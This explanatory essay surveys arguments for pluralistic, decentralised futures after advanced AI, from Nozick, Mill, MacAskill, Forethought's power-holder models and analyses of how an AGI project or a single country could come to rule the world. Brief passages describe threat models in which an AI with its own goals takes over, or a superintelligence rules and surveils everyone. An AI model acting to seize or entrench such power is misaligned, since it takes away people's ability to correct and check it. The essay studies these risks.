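# Advanced AI and the prospects for a pluralistic, decentralised future

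## What would a pluralistic, decentralised future be?

A pluralistic, decentralised future is one in which many communities live by different values, customs and laws, and no single person, state, company or machine decides for all of them. Political philosophers debated such futures long before computers existed. Advanced AI has revived the debate because a technology that can do most of the world's thinking, persuading and policing could let one group dominate everyone else, or could give small groups more independence than they have ever had. It might also make cultures more alike, whoever is in charge.

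Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in all domains. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI, and it might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, compares it to a chain reaction in plutonium. If capability grows at a rate proportional to its present level, it doubles at regular intervals, and much depends on whether a doubling takes days or years. New software can take minutes to write, while new hardware may take months or years. An explosion also requires that an AI matching a human researcher cost less to run than the researcher's wage. If it costs a million dollars an hour, it will not set off an explosion, because people do the same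 work more cheaply.

The speed of AI progress affects who ends up in charge. A developer whose lead widens within days may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the world. If the same progress takes decades, competitors have time to catch up, and a multipolar world is more likely, in which several independent powers persist and none can dictate to the rest.

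The alternative to a multipolar world is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart would all qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that separate powers may fail to solve. But when a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours can overtake it or inspire reform, whereas a bad singleton has no neighbours and its people have nowhere else to go. Bostrom thinks it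 more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that it might last for ever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

That would be lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes practically irreversible. Values can lock in as well as regimes. Forethought is a research institute that studies the transition to a world with AGI. Its essay *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that risk forcing civilisation onto one trajectory.

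### Power, ways of life and the freedom to leave

People discussing a decentralised future often treat three separate matters as one: how many parties hold power, how many ways of life exist, and whether people can change or leave the one they live in. Each can vary without the others.

Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario combines a single power with many ways of life. One superintelligence runs the Earth, watches everyone through a bracelet that can also sedate or kill, and has divided the planet into sectors that people can choose between. There are sectors for learning, art, parties, wilderness and old-fashioned farming, and many for different religions. Universal rules include bans on harming other people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Sectors can add local rules. Some religious sectors have many, and the libertarian sector has none. People can move between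 sectors quickly and, at least initially, whenever they like, and the AI makes sure that every child learns of this freedom. Anyone who breaks a local rule can accept the punishment or leave that sector for good. Tegmark gives the example of two women who become lovers in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can serve the sentence or leave, but if they leave, they can see their old friends again only if the friends leave too.

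The inhabitants have variety and are free to leave their community, although leaving requires sacrifices. However, they have no share in power and cannot move anywhere outside the AI's universal rules. Those who want humans to have more say over their society keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

A singleton could interfere much less in people's lives. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios from Tegmark's book, including a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose one goal is to prevent the creation of another while interfering as little as necessary. People would be free to manage the rest of their affairs, even disastrously. Bostrom had already allowed for a singleton that its inhabitants hardly notice, which enforces a few background conditions and might deliberately increase its own internal diversity.

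Rival powers may share a single culture. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Max Ramsahoye, 2026) describes how a monoculture, a world in which one culture has displaced the others, could arise without conquest. A set of ideas that spreads better than its competitors replaces them in one society after another, though nobody intends the overall result. This process doesn't merge the societies' armies or treasuries, so two states with the same films, language and manners can still go to war over a border.

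At the extreme, though, the number of cultures does affect the number of powers. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same goals, Bostrom would count the shared goals and their adherents as an agency, and so as a singleton, even with no government. Sameness also makes political unification easier, even if it doesn't bring it about. Tegmark thinks the technology of 2017 would probably have been enough to run a world with one language, one culture, one set of values and equal prosperity under a single government.

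Having both many powers and many cultures does not guarantee anyone's freedom either. In what Ramsahoye calls "meta-dystopian enclosure", every state seals itself off for fear of foreign influence. AI screens all incoming information, and at the extreme a state designs its members' minds so that they never want to leave. Power in that world is about as dispersed as it can be, yet each person lives under a local lock-in.

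Ramsahoye places enclosure on a grid with two variables. "Cultural integrity" is how well a community maintains its own culture over time, and "membrane permeability" is how easily people and ideas cross its boundary. High integrity with low permeability gives enclosure, and the reverse gives monoculture. Where both are low, communities lose their identity and nobody can found new communities. Ramsahoye favours the corner where both are high, with enough protection to prevent a hostile takeover. However, the grid has no axis for power. Tegmark's sector world has strict local rules and open borders, so it seems to belong in the favoured corner even though one machine rules all of it.

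### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick worked out how variety and the freedom to leave might fit together. Ramsahoye thinks Nozick's picture has arguably become the closest thing researchers in AI alignment and neighbouring communities have to a consensus about a good post-AGI society.

Nozick observes that the best possible world for one person will not be the best for another, and asks in what sense a world could be best for each person in it. Suppose that someone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power. They can stay, or imagine a world they would prefer and move there, and the people in that world can do the same. Nozick calls a world that all rational inhabitants can leave in this way an association, and one that some of them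 are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and that they believe would be stable.

Under this condition, a stable association cannot contain a smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own, because they would secede. An absolute monarch who exploits everybody else therefore ends up alone, since the subjects can imagine the same world without the monarch. The condition is related to the core in game theory, the set of allocations that no coalition could improve on for all its members by acting on its own.

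Nozick then turns the question round. When the others decide whether to leave one person behind, they face the same choice as if they already lived apart and were considering that person's application to join. They will admit the newcomer only if

what they gain from the person's membership ≥ what they give up to get it.

So no association gives a person more than the person is worth to it. Nor can it give much less, because a dissatisfied member can imagine any number of rival associations, and these bid against one another. Each person therefore receives their marginal contribution, the difference their presence makes to the others, much as a worker would in a perfectly competitive labour market. The exception is an association whose members unanimously accept some other rule, such as equal shares.

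The argument must bar anyone from knowingly imagining people whose strongest wish is to live in the imagined world. Otherwise, a tyrant could imagine a world of contented slaves. Nozick admitted that the argument also has gaps. He did not show that stable associations exist. If a community of n members produced n² units of welfare and divided them equally, each member would receive n, so everyone would keep leaving for larger communities. The definition of stability is also circular, because whether one association is stable depends on whether others are. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers this circularity harmless but grants that it may be impossible to spell out the condition in a finite number of steps.

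In the actual world, real communities take the place of imagined ones. People may enter them if the members agree, leave them at will, and try to reshape them. Nozick calls the arrangement that permits this the framework, a word also used more generally for the shared minimum rules under which different communities coexist. The model fits the actual world only roughly. People cannot create like-minded neighbours at will. Communities interfere with each other and need some way to settle disputes. Learning about other places and moving there takes effort, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. As Bader points out, these differences affect what a community's stability proves. People may stay because moving is too hard or because someone stops them. Their staying shows that the community is the best they can conceive only if neither is the case. A sealed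 state in Ramsahoye's enclosure might never lose a citizen, but this would not show that its citizens could conceive of nothing better.

Nozick gives several arguments for the framework. People differ in temperament and aims, and they will not agree on how to trade off goods that no society can have all at once. Another argument would hold even if one kind of society were best for everyone, because somebody would still have to find out which. Nozick distinguishes two ways of doing this, design devices and filter devices. With a design device, people think about what the best society would be, settle on one description, and pattern everything on it. A superintelligence that computed the best society and then installed it would also be using a design device. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates those that fail.

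In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by trying them out and then leaving or modifying the ones they find defective. Filtering suits designers who know what they want to avoid better than they know what they want, because rejecting bad candidates generally takes less knowledge than constructing a good one. A filter can also become more selective over time, as people who have lived in better communities turn down patterns they would once have accepted and the proposals for new communities improve. A society with written records can even retry a discarded pattern when conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do. Any group of "visionaries and crackpots" may still design a community and look for members, but it can't force anyone to join.

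The communities inside the framework need not be liberal. A commune may make equal sharing a condition of membership, and another community may restrict which books circulate. Bader stresses that the framework allows diversity without requiring it, and that if everyone had the same preferences, a single homogeneous community would be the right outcome. Those Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, who are willing to force everyone into one pattern, have reason to oppose the framework. Missionary utopians, who hope to persuade everyone, can accept it, as can "existential" utopians, who ask only that their own pattern exist somewhere.

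Nozick's framework protects the freedom to leave and lets people's choices determine how many ways of life there are. It specifies much less about who holds power, the third matter that people conflate with these two. Nozick identified the framework with a minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people's rights, and he listed the role of a central authority among the problems he had not solved.

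### From visions to paths

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* predates the debate about AGI, which has produced its own positive visions. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, sorts them into five rough families. In one, material abundance, easier bargaining through AI agents and strong defences would make cooperation more rewarding than conflict. Liberal pluralism, the closest to Nozick, holds that nobody may impose a utopia on others, and relies on exit rights, which protect a person's ability to leave a community and to join or found another. Waypoint visions, among them William MacAskill's "viatopia", aim for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future but has not yet settled what that future will be. Under a cosmic bargain, humanity would accept a bounded share of the universe in a settlement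 with its AI successors. Under preference extrapolation, AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and then act on it.

A single future could combine several of these ideas, but they differ in kind. A cosmic bargain specifies an end state, whereas liberal pluralism specifies a process and leaves the result open. The essay also attributes much of the disagreement between their supporters to prior beliefs about which AI dangers are worst, whether attack will be easier than defence, and whether there are moral truths that a capable enough reasoner could discover.

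Most of the visions describe an end state but not how to reach it. The transition may be the most dangerous period, with AI capabilities rising, institutions for coordination unfinished and power still contested. The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that its author had yet to see any especially plausible trajectory that respects human interests after AGI, and thought the best available plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

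There are exceptions. In July 2026 the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* released *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced it to the EA Forum as a best guess at how humanity should navigate the creation of superintelligence. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technology, has traced two courses of development to 2035, with timelines and enabling conditions for each. As *Two new AI futures mapped out* explains, one centres on "tool AI", systems that people use as instruments and that do not act as independent agents. The other centres on d/acc, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to speed up defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of others.

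A development path is the route that AI and the society around it take up to the point at which the technology determines who holds power. Six variables distinguish these paths. Two of them, the speed of progress and the number of leading developers, tend to change together. Tegmark reasons that if several companies could sell the same machine labour, competition would drive its price down to almost nothing, and none of them would earn the windfall profits that a single leader could use to gain power.

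The number of AI developers can be misleading without knowing who owns and directs them. A single project might belong to one company or to a consortium of forty states, and ten companies might all take orders from the same government. Openness is another variable. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, but a developer that keeps the parameters on its own servers can cut a user off at any time. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that pluralism needs wide access to AI capabilities, but that wide access also makes misuse easier.

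How much that misuse matters depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending against attack. Small powers can survive beside large ones when defence is easy. If attack is easier, some people who dislike the idea of a singleton come to prefer one anyway because they think it may be the only stable arrangement. Bostrom expected reliable lie detection and better surveillance to make a singleton easier to form, and wider use of cryptography to obstruct the kinds that depend on strong central control.

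The last variable is which institutions are in place when AI becomes decisive. Exit rights, for example, need courts, treaties or constitutions that can restrain even a very powerful violator. Liberal pluralists have said little about what could do this if the violator is far more capable than the enforcer.

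## Why prefer many ways of life to the one judged best?

Liberal pluralists would leave people free to live in many different ways even if someone could show that one way was better than the rest. Some arguments for this position depend on our not knowing what the best life is, and would no longer apply if a person or a superintelligence discovered it, but others still would.

### Different lives suit different people

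Nozick made his case partly by listing people and asking whether one kind of life is best for all of them. The list includes Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Buddha, Frank Sinatra, Pablo Picasso and some thirty other figures, along with "you, and your parents" (Essential Scholars, 2023).

He did not think this made values a matter of taste. The blog post *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) quotes his starting premise, that for each person some kind of life is objectively best. His case for many communities also requires the best lives to differ so much from person to person that no single community could contain them all. Difference alone is not enough, since a monk and a jazz singer can live in the same large city. But some people may thrive only in a town where everyone keeps the sabbath. So the argument supports separate communities mainly for ways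 of life that depend on like-minded company.

Nozick's argument also takes the existing differences between people as given. A civilisation that could design minds might produce people who all flourish in the same conditions, and his list would give nobody a reason to object to that.

### Learning from other people's lives

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave room for different experiments in living, because people find out what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) summarises a present-day version of this argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They argue that society gains when people care intensely about different things, because some then work on curing cancer while others help the homeless. It also gains when a few people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these will be mistaken,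 but one or two may be real advances, like the first calls to abolish slavery.

A low success rate is acceptable here because a failed commune mostly hurts its members, whereas anyone can copy a successful one. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the right institutions for the far future. They argue that democracies benefit from a similar asymmetry, because voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, without having to recognise the best policy in advance. They expect this to matter more in future, because the range of possible trajectories will be wider and a long-lived dictator could entrench a bad policy for longer.

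If experiments in living ever produced a clear winner, though, Mill's argument would become a reason to copy it. The experiments also produce knowledge only if people compare the results, which people in sealed communities would not do.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill observes that writers since Plato have described scores of ideal societies that now look quite dystopian. Each generation was confident despite making mistakes that its descendants found obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad to later and wiser people, so he rejects "utopianism", the strategy of choosing an ideal end state and aiming for it.

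MacAskill is also dissatisfied with the usual alternative, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. On this approach, people solve the most urgent problems one by one, with no larger picture of where society should go. He objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once. Someone will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security, and that choice is hard to make without such a picture.

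MacAskill's third option is viatopia, an intermediate society that has not yet decided where it is going. Such a society is like adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still head for higher ground and look around. MacAskill takes John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and applies it to whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) had earlier described viatopia as a state in which "many different moral points of view can flourish".

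Variety in a viatopia is a means of working out which future to aim for. MacAskill's reasoning supports it for as long as people remain unsure, which could be a very long time but need not be forever.

Goldstein and Salib worry that viatopia is less liberal than it sounds. MacAskill formally defines it as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose that a small, well-meaning group could seize power, end democracy and reach exactly 50%, but with only a 20% chance of success, while ordinary liberal institutions would certainly reach 45%. The coup's expected value is only 0.2 × 50% = 10%, but it offers the only chance of meeting the formal definition. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option a viatopian should choose. The example seems damaging only if viatopians should pursue the threshold regardless of expected value. MacAskill's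 definition suggests that they should also care about expected value, in which case they would choose the liberal institutions.

Their objection to the "long reflection" is harder to answer. The long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier as one form viatopia might take, is a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what a flourishing society would be. A research agenda quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) suggests that it might last tens of thousands of years and should perhaps come before any irreversible decision, such as spreading to the stars. But growth of 3% a year makes an economy more than 350 times larger in two centuries. So a 200-year pause to prepare for that much change would have to prevent even modest growth.

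In an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. An authority that preserved humanity's options in this way would therefore need enough power to eliminate them, and a decentralised world would have to trust it not to use its power for that purpose.

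Defenders reply that nobody needs to freeze the world. *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord never meant the proposal to be exact, and that AI could do an enormous amount of the necessary thinking quickly. Stefan Torges, writing in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, agrees only in part, because he thinks AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". Simulations of a person's future reflection could show what that person would eventually conclude, but they could not settle whether the later self has any authority over the present one. Torges compares deferring to that later self with asking a wise friend to make all one's decisions. A similar difficulty arises in politics. If a superintelligence finished reflecting in an hour and reached conclusions that most people found bizarre, society could impose them by force or let the AI argue for them in public like anybody else. Goldstein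 and Salib consider only the second option liberal, and they suspect that the AI would struggle to convince people.

### Rulers whom nobody can check

Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known today, would object even to a ruler who really was wise. They count a person as unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so they consider a slave with a kind master unfree.

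*The Liberalism of Refuge* argues that a monarchy was liberal only if it also had a parliament or a nobility with real power, so that a citizen who fell out of favour with the king could turn to someone else for protection. Likewise, it says, a democracy is liberal only if people can find refuge from the leaders who speak for the majority. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, people can choose among sectors but have no such refuge, because one AI controls every sector.

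This argument is about power and would apply equally in a world with a single culture. It leaves open how much welfare people should give up to avoid a good master. Dividing the world into small pieces doesn't by itself prevent domination either, because a village elder can dominate villagers who have nowhere else to go as thoroughly as an emperor can.

### How many power-holders would be best?

Someone who cares only about outcomes may also want power spread widely, because a larger group is more likely to include a person with the right values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many "power-holders" there should be, meaning people with a real share in deciding how the future's resources are used.

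The main model, which comes from MacAskill, has three types of power-holder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with societies of diverse, flourishing beings, and the model treats this as the correct goal. "Rivals" want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", the great majority, would be happy with a pleasant Milky Way and care little about the rest. After an intelligence explosion, an auction sells off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, distant ones stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide these in proportion to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the fraction of the possible value that the future achieves is

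B / (B + R).

If there are no bodhisattvas, it is zero. Let p be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas and q the proportion who are rivals. A random group of N power-holders contains neither type with probability (1 − p − q)^N. If it contains at least one of them, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). So the expected value is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

In Forethought's example, each of the two types makes up 1 in 10,000 people. Rule by one person then has an expected value of 0.0001. As the ruling group grows, the expected value rises steeply while each new member may be the first bodhisattva, then levels off at one half once the group almost certainly includes both types.

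Forethought then adds "destroyers", who would wreck everything if they could, perhaps by triggering the decay of the vacuum itself or by threatening to. One destroyer reduces the value to zero. If their proportion is d, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N].

The table shows this calculation for a destroyer rate of 1 in 100,000. The figures illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

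| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Adding power-holders never lowers the expected value if there are no destroyers, but if there are, the value peaks at about 0.41 with roughly 15,000 power-holders. It then falls because a newcomer is more likely to be the first destroyer than a bodhisattva the group still lacks. If destroyers are ten times rarer, the best group size rises to about 26,500 and the peak value to 0.48. If they are ten times more common, the best size drops to about 5,500 and the peak value to 0.19. With 100,000 power-holders, ensuring that nobody could destroy everything would raise the expected value from 0.18 to 0.50, whereas cutting the group to its best size would raise it only to 0.41.

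Nobody knows the true proportions. Forethought multiplies the chance that someone is strongly committed to doing good (0.1–50%), the chance that they then reflect in the right way (10–50%) and the chance that they start from the right intuitions (1–100%), which gives a range from one person in four to one in a million. It guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, which makes extra power-holders beneficial up to about 10,000. But it gives this part of the analysis less weight because it thinks a lone destroyer probably could not succeed. The other power-holders could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

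Another Forethought model concerns moral public goods, which everybody values a little but nobody values enough to fund alone. Suppose each person values a unit spent on the shared good at a fraction m of a unit spent on their own favourite project. If N people each contribute a unit, each gives up 1 and receives m × N, so the deal is worthwhile only when N is at least 1/m. Forethought thinks m could plausibly be as low as one in a million, so enlarging the group could keep helping until it reaches about a million people.

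In another model, sharing power among more people improves the quality of reflection. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, human or artificial, and having ten to a hundred equals who disagree fixes most of this problem. Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who champions a rare value that everyone else has missed. These gains stop at around 10,000 people, because a group of that size probably includes a "superreflector", someone who instructs AIs to build the strongest case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones.

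Putting these together, Forethought estimates that the optimal number of power-holders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Its best guess is that the true number is higher, because its models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of people who tend to seize it. The models also assume that, under the correct morality, value grows linearly with resources, so twice as much space is twice as good. If returns diminish instead, the case for diversity is probably stronger.

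A more serious weakness is the assumption that power-holders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Employees of one AI company who carried out a coup together would be far more alike, and a thousand colleagues who shared an outlook might count for little more than one person in the formula. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing milder concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

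The main model's case for spreading power depends largely on the easygoers. If everybody were either a bodhisattva or a rival, p + q would equal 1, and having a million power-holders instead of one would make the result more predictable without raising its expected value. Forethought accepts that a few bodhisattvas add little once more than a tenth of power-holders are rivals, and that people may want more of the universe after they have reflected. In that case, much depends on moral trade (voluntary exchange between parties with different values) and on whether threats undermine it.

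The model is also very different from pluralism as Nozick or Mill understood it. Ten thousand people are roughly one in 800,000 of those now alive, so the recommended range would include a fairly narrow oligarchy. The model scores every outcome by a single correct morality, and diversity helps because it raises the chance that somebody with that morality gets a share.

### Variety for its own sake

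In all these arguments, variety is useful for something else. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill argues that variety is also valuable in itself, an idea he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds of equal size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and extremely different lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most people would probably prefer Variety, but almost every standard theory of population ethics ranks Homogeneity higher.

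If everybody in Variety were as well off as its best-off member, some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off, so the resulting world would be better than Variety. That world would have the same distribution of welfare as Homogeneity. If only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. Digital minds would make this a practical matter, because a civilisation could search for the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and run endless copies of it.

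MacAskill's alternative makes the value of an experience depend on how many similar ones already exist. He pictures the possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience brightens its own spot and the spots nearby, with diminishing returns and an upper limit. Total value is the brightness of the whole wheel, minus a similar sum for bad experiences. For example, if x units of welfare at one spot give brightness x/(1 + x), with no spill-over, then ten units are worth 10/11, or about 0.9, when they are all at the same spot, and 10 × 1/2 = 5 when there is one at each of ten distant spots.

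He supports this partly by asking what people would choose within a single life. If that life were extraordinarily long, most would want many different wonderful experiences, even if repeating the best one would never bore them. He also thinks Michelangelo's original *David* was worth more than any of its replicas.

Commenters on the newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* objected that variety is good for the people who live amid it, who would otherwise never meet anyone unlike themselves, and that this explains the intuition that variety is valuable. One also objected that, on the paper's view, if enough people had already enjoyed a certain kind of bliss, it could be better to let one person taste the first M&M in history than to give that bliss to infinitely many people in misery. MacAskill presents the view as a draft and grants that some of its implications for very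 bad worlds are hard to accept.

Even if he is right, the view offers limited support for a pluralistic future. It behaves much like ordinary utilitarianism until there are vast numbers of near-duplicates. It also values different experiences, and one ruler with a catalogue of them could produce the full range without giving anybody a choice. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives, and that no planner could work this out in advance. If so, producing the full range would require many people exploring independently.

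### The case for convergence

Nobody wants rival theories of cholera to persist for the sake of variety. If moral questions also have discoverable answers, lasting disagreement means that many people are still wrong and are using resources badly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. MacAskill's earlier estimate was below 1%, which suggests that there is little evidence to constrain the number. They think that the best futures are a narrow target and that people probably won't converge on it unaided. On this view, most communities in a plural future would waste most of their resources.

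But the same pessimism is also a reason not to choose one way of life for everybody. If people are unlikely to find the right answer, so is whichever group gets to impose one. The argument for convergence works only if there is a reliable way to tell who is right, and if those who disagree either accept the result or are powerless to resist it. Even someone certain of the truth has to consider the damage a fight would do. Goldstein and Salib expect compromise to become more valuable as enhanced humans and varied AIs widen the range of goals and as new weapons make conflict more destructive.

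Cruelty is a harder problem for pluralists. Mill detested Mormon polygamy but opposed sending outsiders to suppress it, as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. But a child cannot leave, and neither can a digital mind whose owner controls the hardware. A community that filled its territory with suffering minds could also cancel out the good of a flourishing community four to ten times its size if, as MacAskill estimates in *Better Futures*, suffering deserves roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness.

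Most pluralists therefore set limits. Bailey and Nguyen do not welcome Nazis. The philosopher Amélie Rorty, in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, warns that unchecked ethical diversity can lead to chaos, and thinks people need common principles even if they interpret them differently. Pluralists who accept such limits agree with advocates of convergence that some ways of life should not exist, and the remaining dispute is about which ones. Enforcing the limits inside a community requires someone with the power to intervene there.

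A diverse world might also stop producing anything new. Goldstein and Salib imagine a moral visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome arguments, and who may die there without followers. An evangelist who preaches to everyone spreads his ideas, but may hear something that changes his mind. They conclude that isolation tends to lose out, provided that it is hard to sustain and that open debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. Advanced AI could make isolation easy. A sealed community whose machines fed, defended and entertained it could keep the same customs for ten thousand years, whatever its neighbours learned. A world of a million such communities would be very diverse, but its moral progress would have ended. Competition would force some of them to change, but it can reward fast growth and military strength as easily as good lives.

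## Could the first builders of superintelligence end up ruling everyone?

A group with enough power could ignore every argument for pluralism. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. They acknowledge that bottlenecks might instead slow AI down until competitors caught up, an AI with goals of its own might take over, or governments might manage the transition together. But they think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and that the stakes are high enough to take the possibility of a de facto world government seriously.

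### From AGI project to world government

Every AGI project has to decide whom its AI will obey. Suppose developers can align AI, meaning they can make it reliably pursue the goals they choose, and the project writes a constitution for its AGI. No constitution covers every case, and someone must be able to amend it, so someone needs the final say. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system the project builds.

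If a large intelligence explosion follows AGI, superintelligence soon arrives, and the project that built it gains a decisive strategic advantage unless somebody quickly stops the project. Hadshar and MacAskill speculate that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, or disarm every other military without bloodshed. It might also use persuasion, sabotage or force to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

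From then on, the project decides how much power everyone else has. It could publish the AI's parameters or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to do either. Even if it treated everyone well, people would depend on its goodwill. Republican philosophers consider a slave with a kind master unfree for the same reason.

How far ahead the project gets depends on three features of the explosion. One is speed, since competitors have less time to catch up when progress is fast. Another is duration, because a burst of progress that soon reaches a ceiling leaves the leader only a little ahead. The last is how much the project depends on outsiders. If each advance requires new chips from a factory in another country, that country can refuse to sell them, but suppliers have no such leverage if the project can improve its AI using only the chips it already owns. Hadshar and MacAskill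 say that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an explosion would be, and that the evidence does not rule out one that is extreme in all three respects.

They think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling everyone. Its government starts with far more military and police power, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, once it is clearly becoming too powerful. A company that escaped government control would be a particularly bad ruler. Its AGI might answer to the chief executive alone. If the AGI answered to the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them, or start ignoring them once the AGI was running. Even a company that followed its own rules would leave power with its largest shareholders.

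A government that steps in prevents the company from ruling, but it also gains the technology, and it already has an army. Only other countries can then restrain it. They might threaten to go to war, or to withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, unless the leading country shared its model. These threats would work less well against a coalition of governments, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include every country in the chip supply chain. Hadshar and MacAskill still think the risk of a world government makes a coalition of democracies more desirable than a single state, because its members could oppose one another if one became authoritarian.

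The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody intervenes in time. If governments believed the argument, they would have strong reasons to act early. Governments left out of the leading project might steal its model, take shortcuts on safety to overtake it, or bomb its data centres. These actions might stop a world government from forming, but they would risk a war or an unsafe superintelligence built in a hurry.

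### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking or threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could simply grow its economy until all others were negligible in comparison.

Ordinary growth would not widen the leader's relative advantage. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same rate, the larger one will still be eight times as large a century later.

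AGI could make growth faster than exponential. An economy with AGI and capable robots can spend its output on more machines that do the work of people, and these produce more output to spend on still more machines. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets larger. In a simple version, the growth of an economy of size Y is proportional to the square of its size:

dY/dt = kY², so that Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

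where Y₀ is the size at the start and k is a constant. Suppose that two separate economies follow this rule, starting at 60 and 40. The larger one initially grows one and a half times as fast, and the difference in their growth rates keeps increasing.

| | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| When the larger has grown tenfold | 600 | 100 | 86% |
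| When the larger has grown a hundredfold | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

With equal exponential growth, the smaller economy would have reached 400 by the time the larger one reached 600.

The formula cannot hold for long, because it gives the larger economy infinite output when the smaller one has only tripled, to 120, and real growth would slow as it approached physical limits. But Davidson's argument only requires growth to speed up until output doubles every couple of years. He thinks output could double within weeks at the limits of technology. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and if they are right, the argument fails.

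Trade also changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining three-quarters and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the US might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies already produce more than half.

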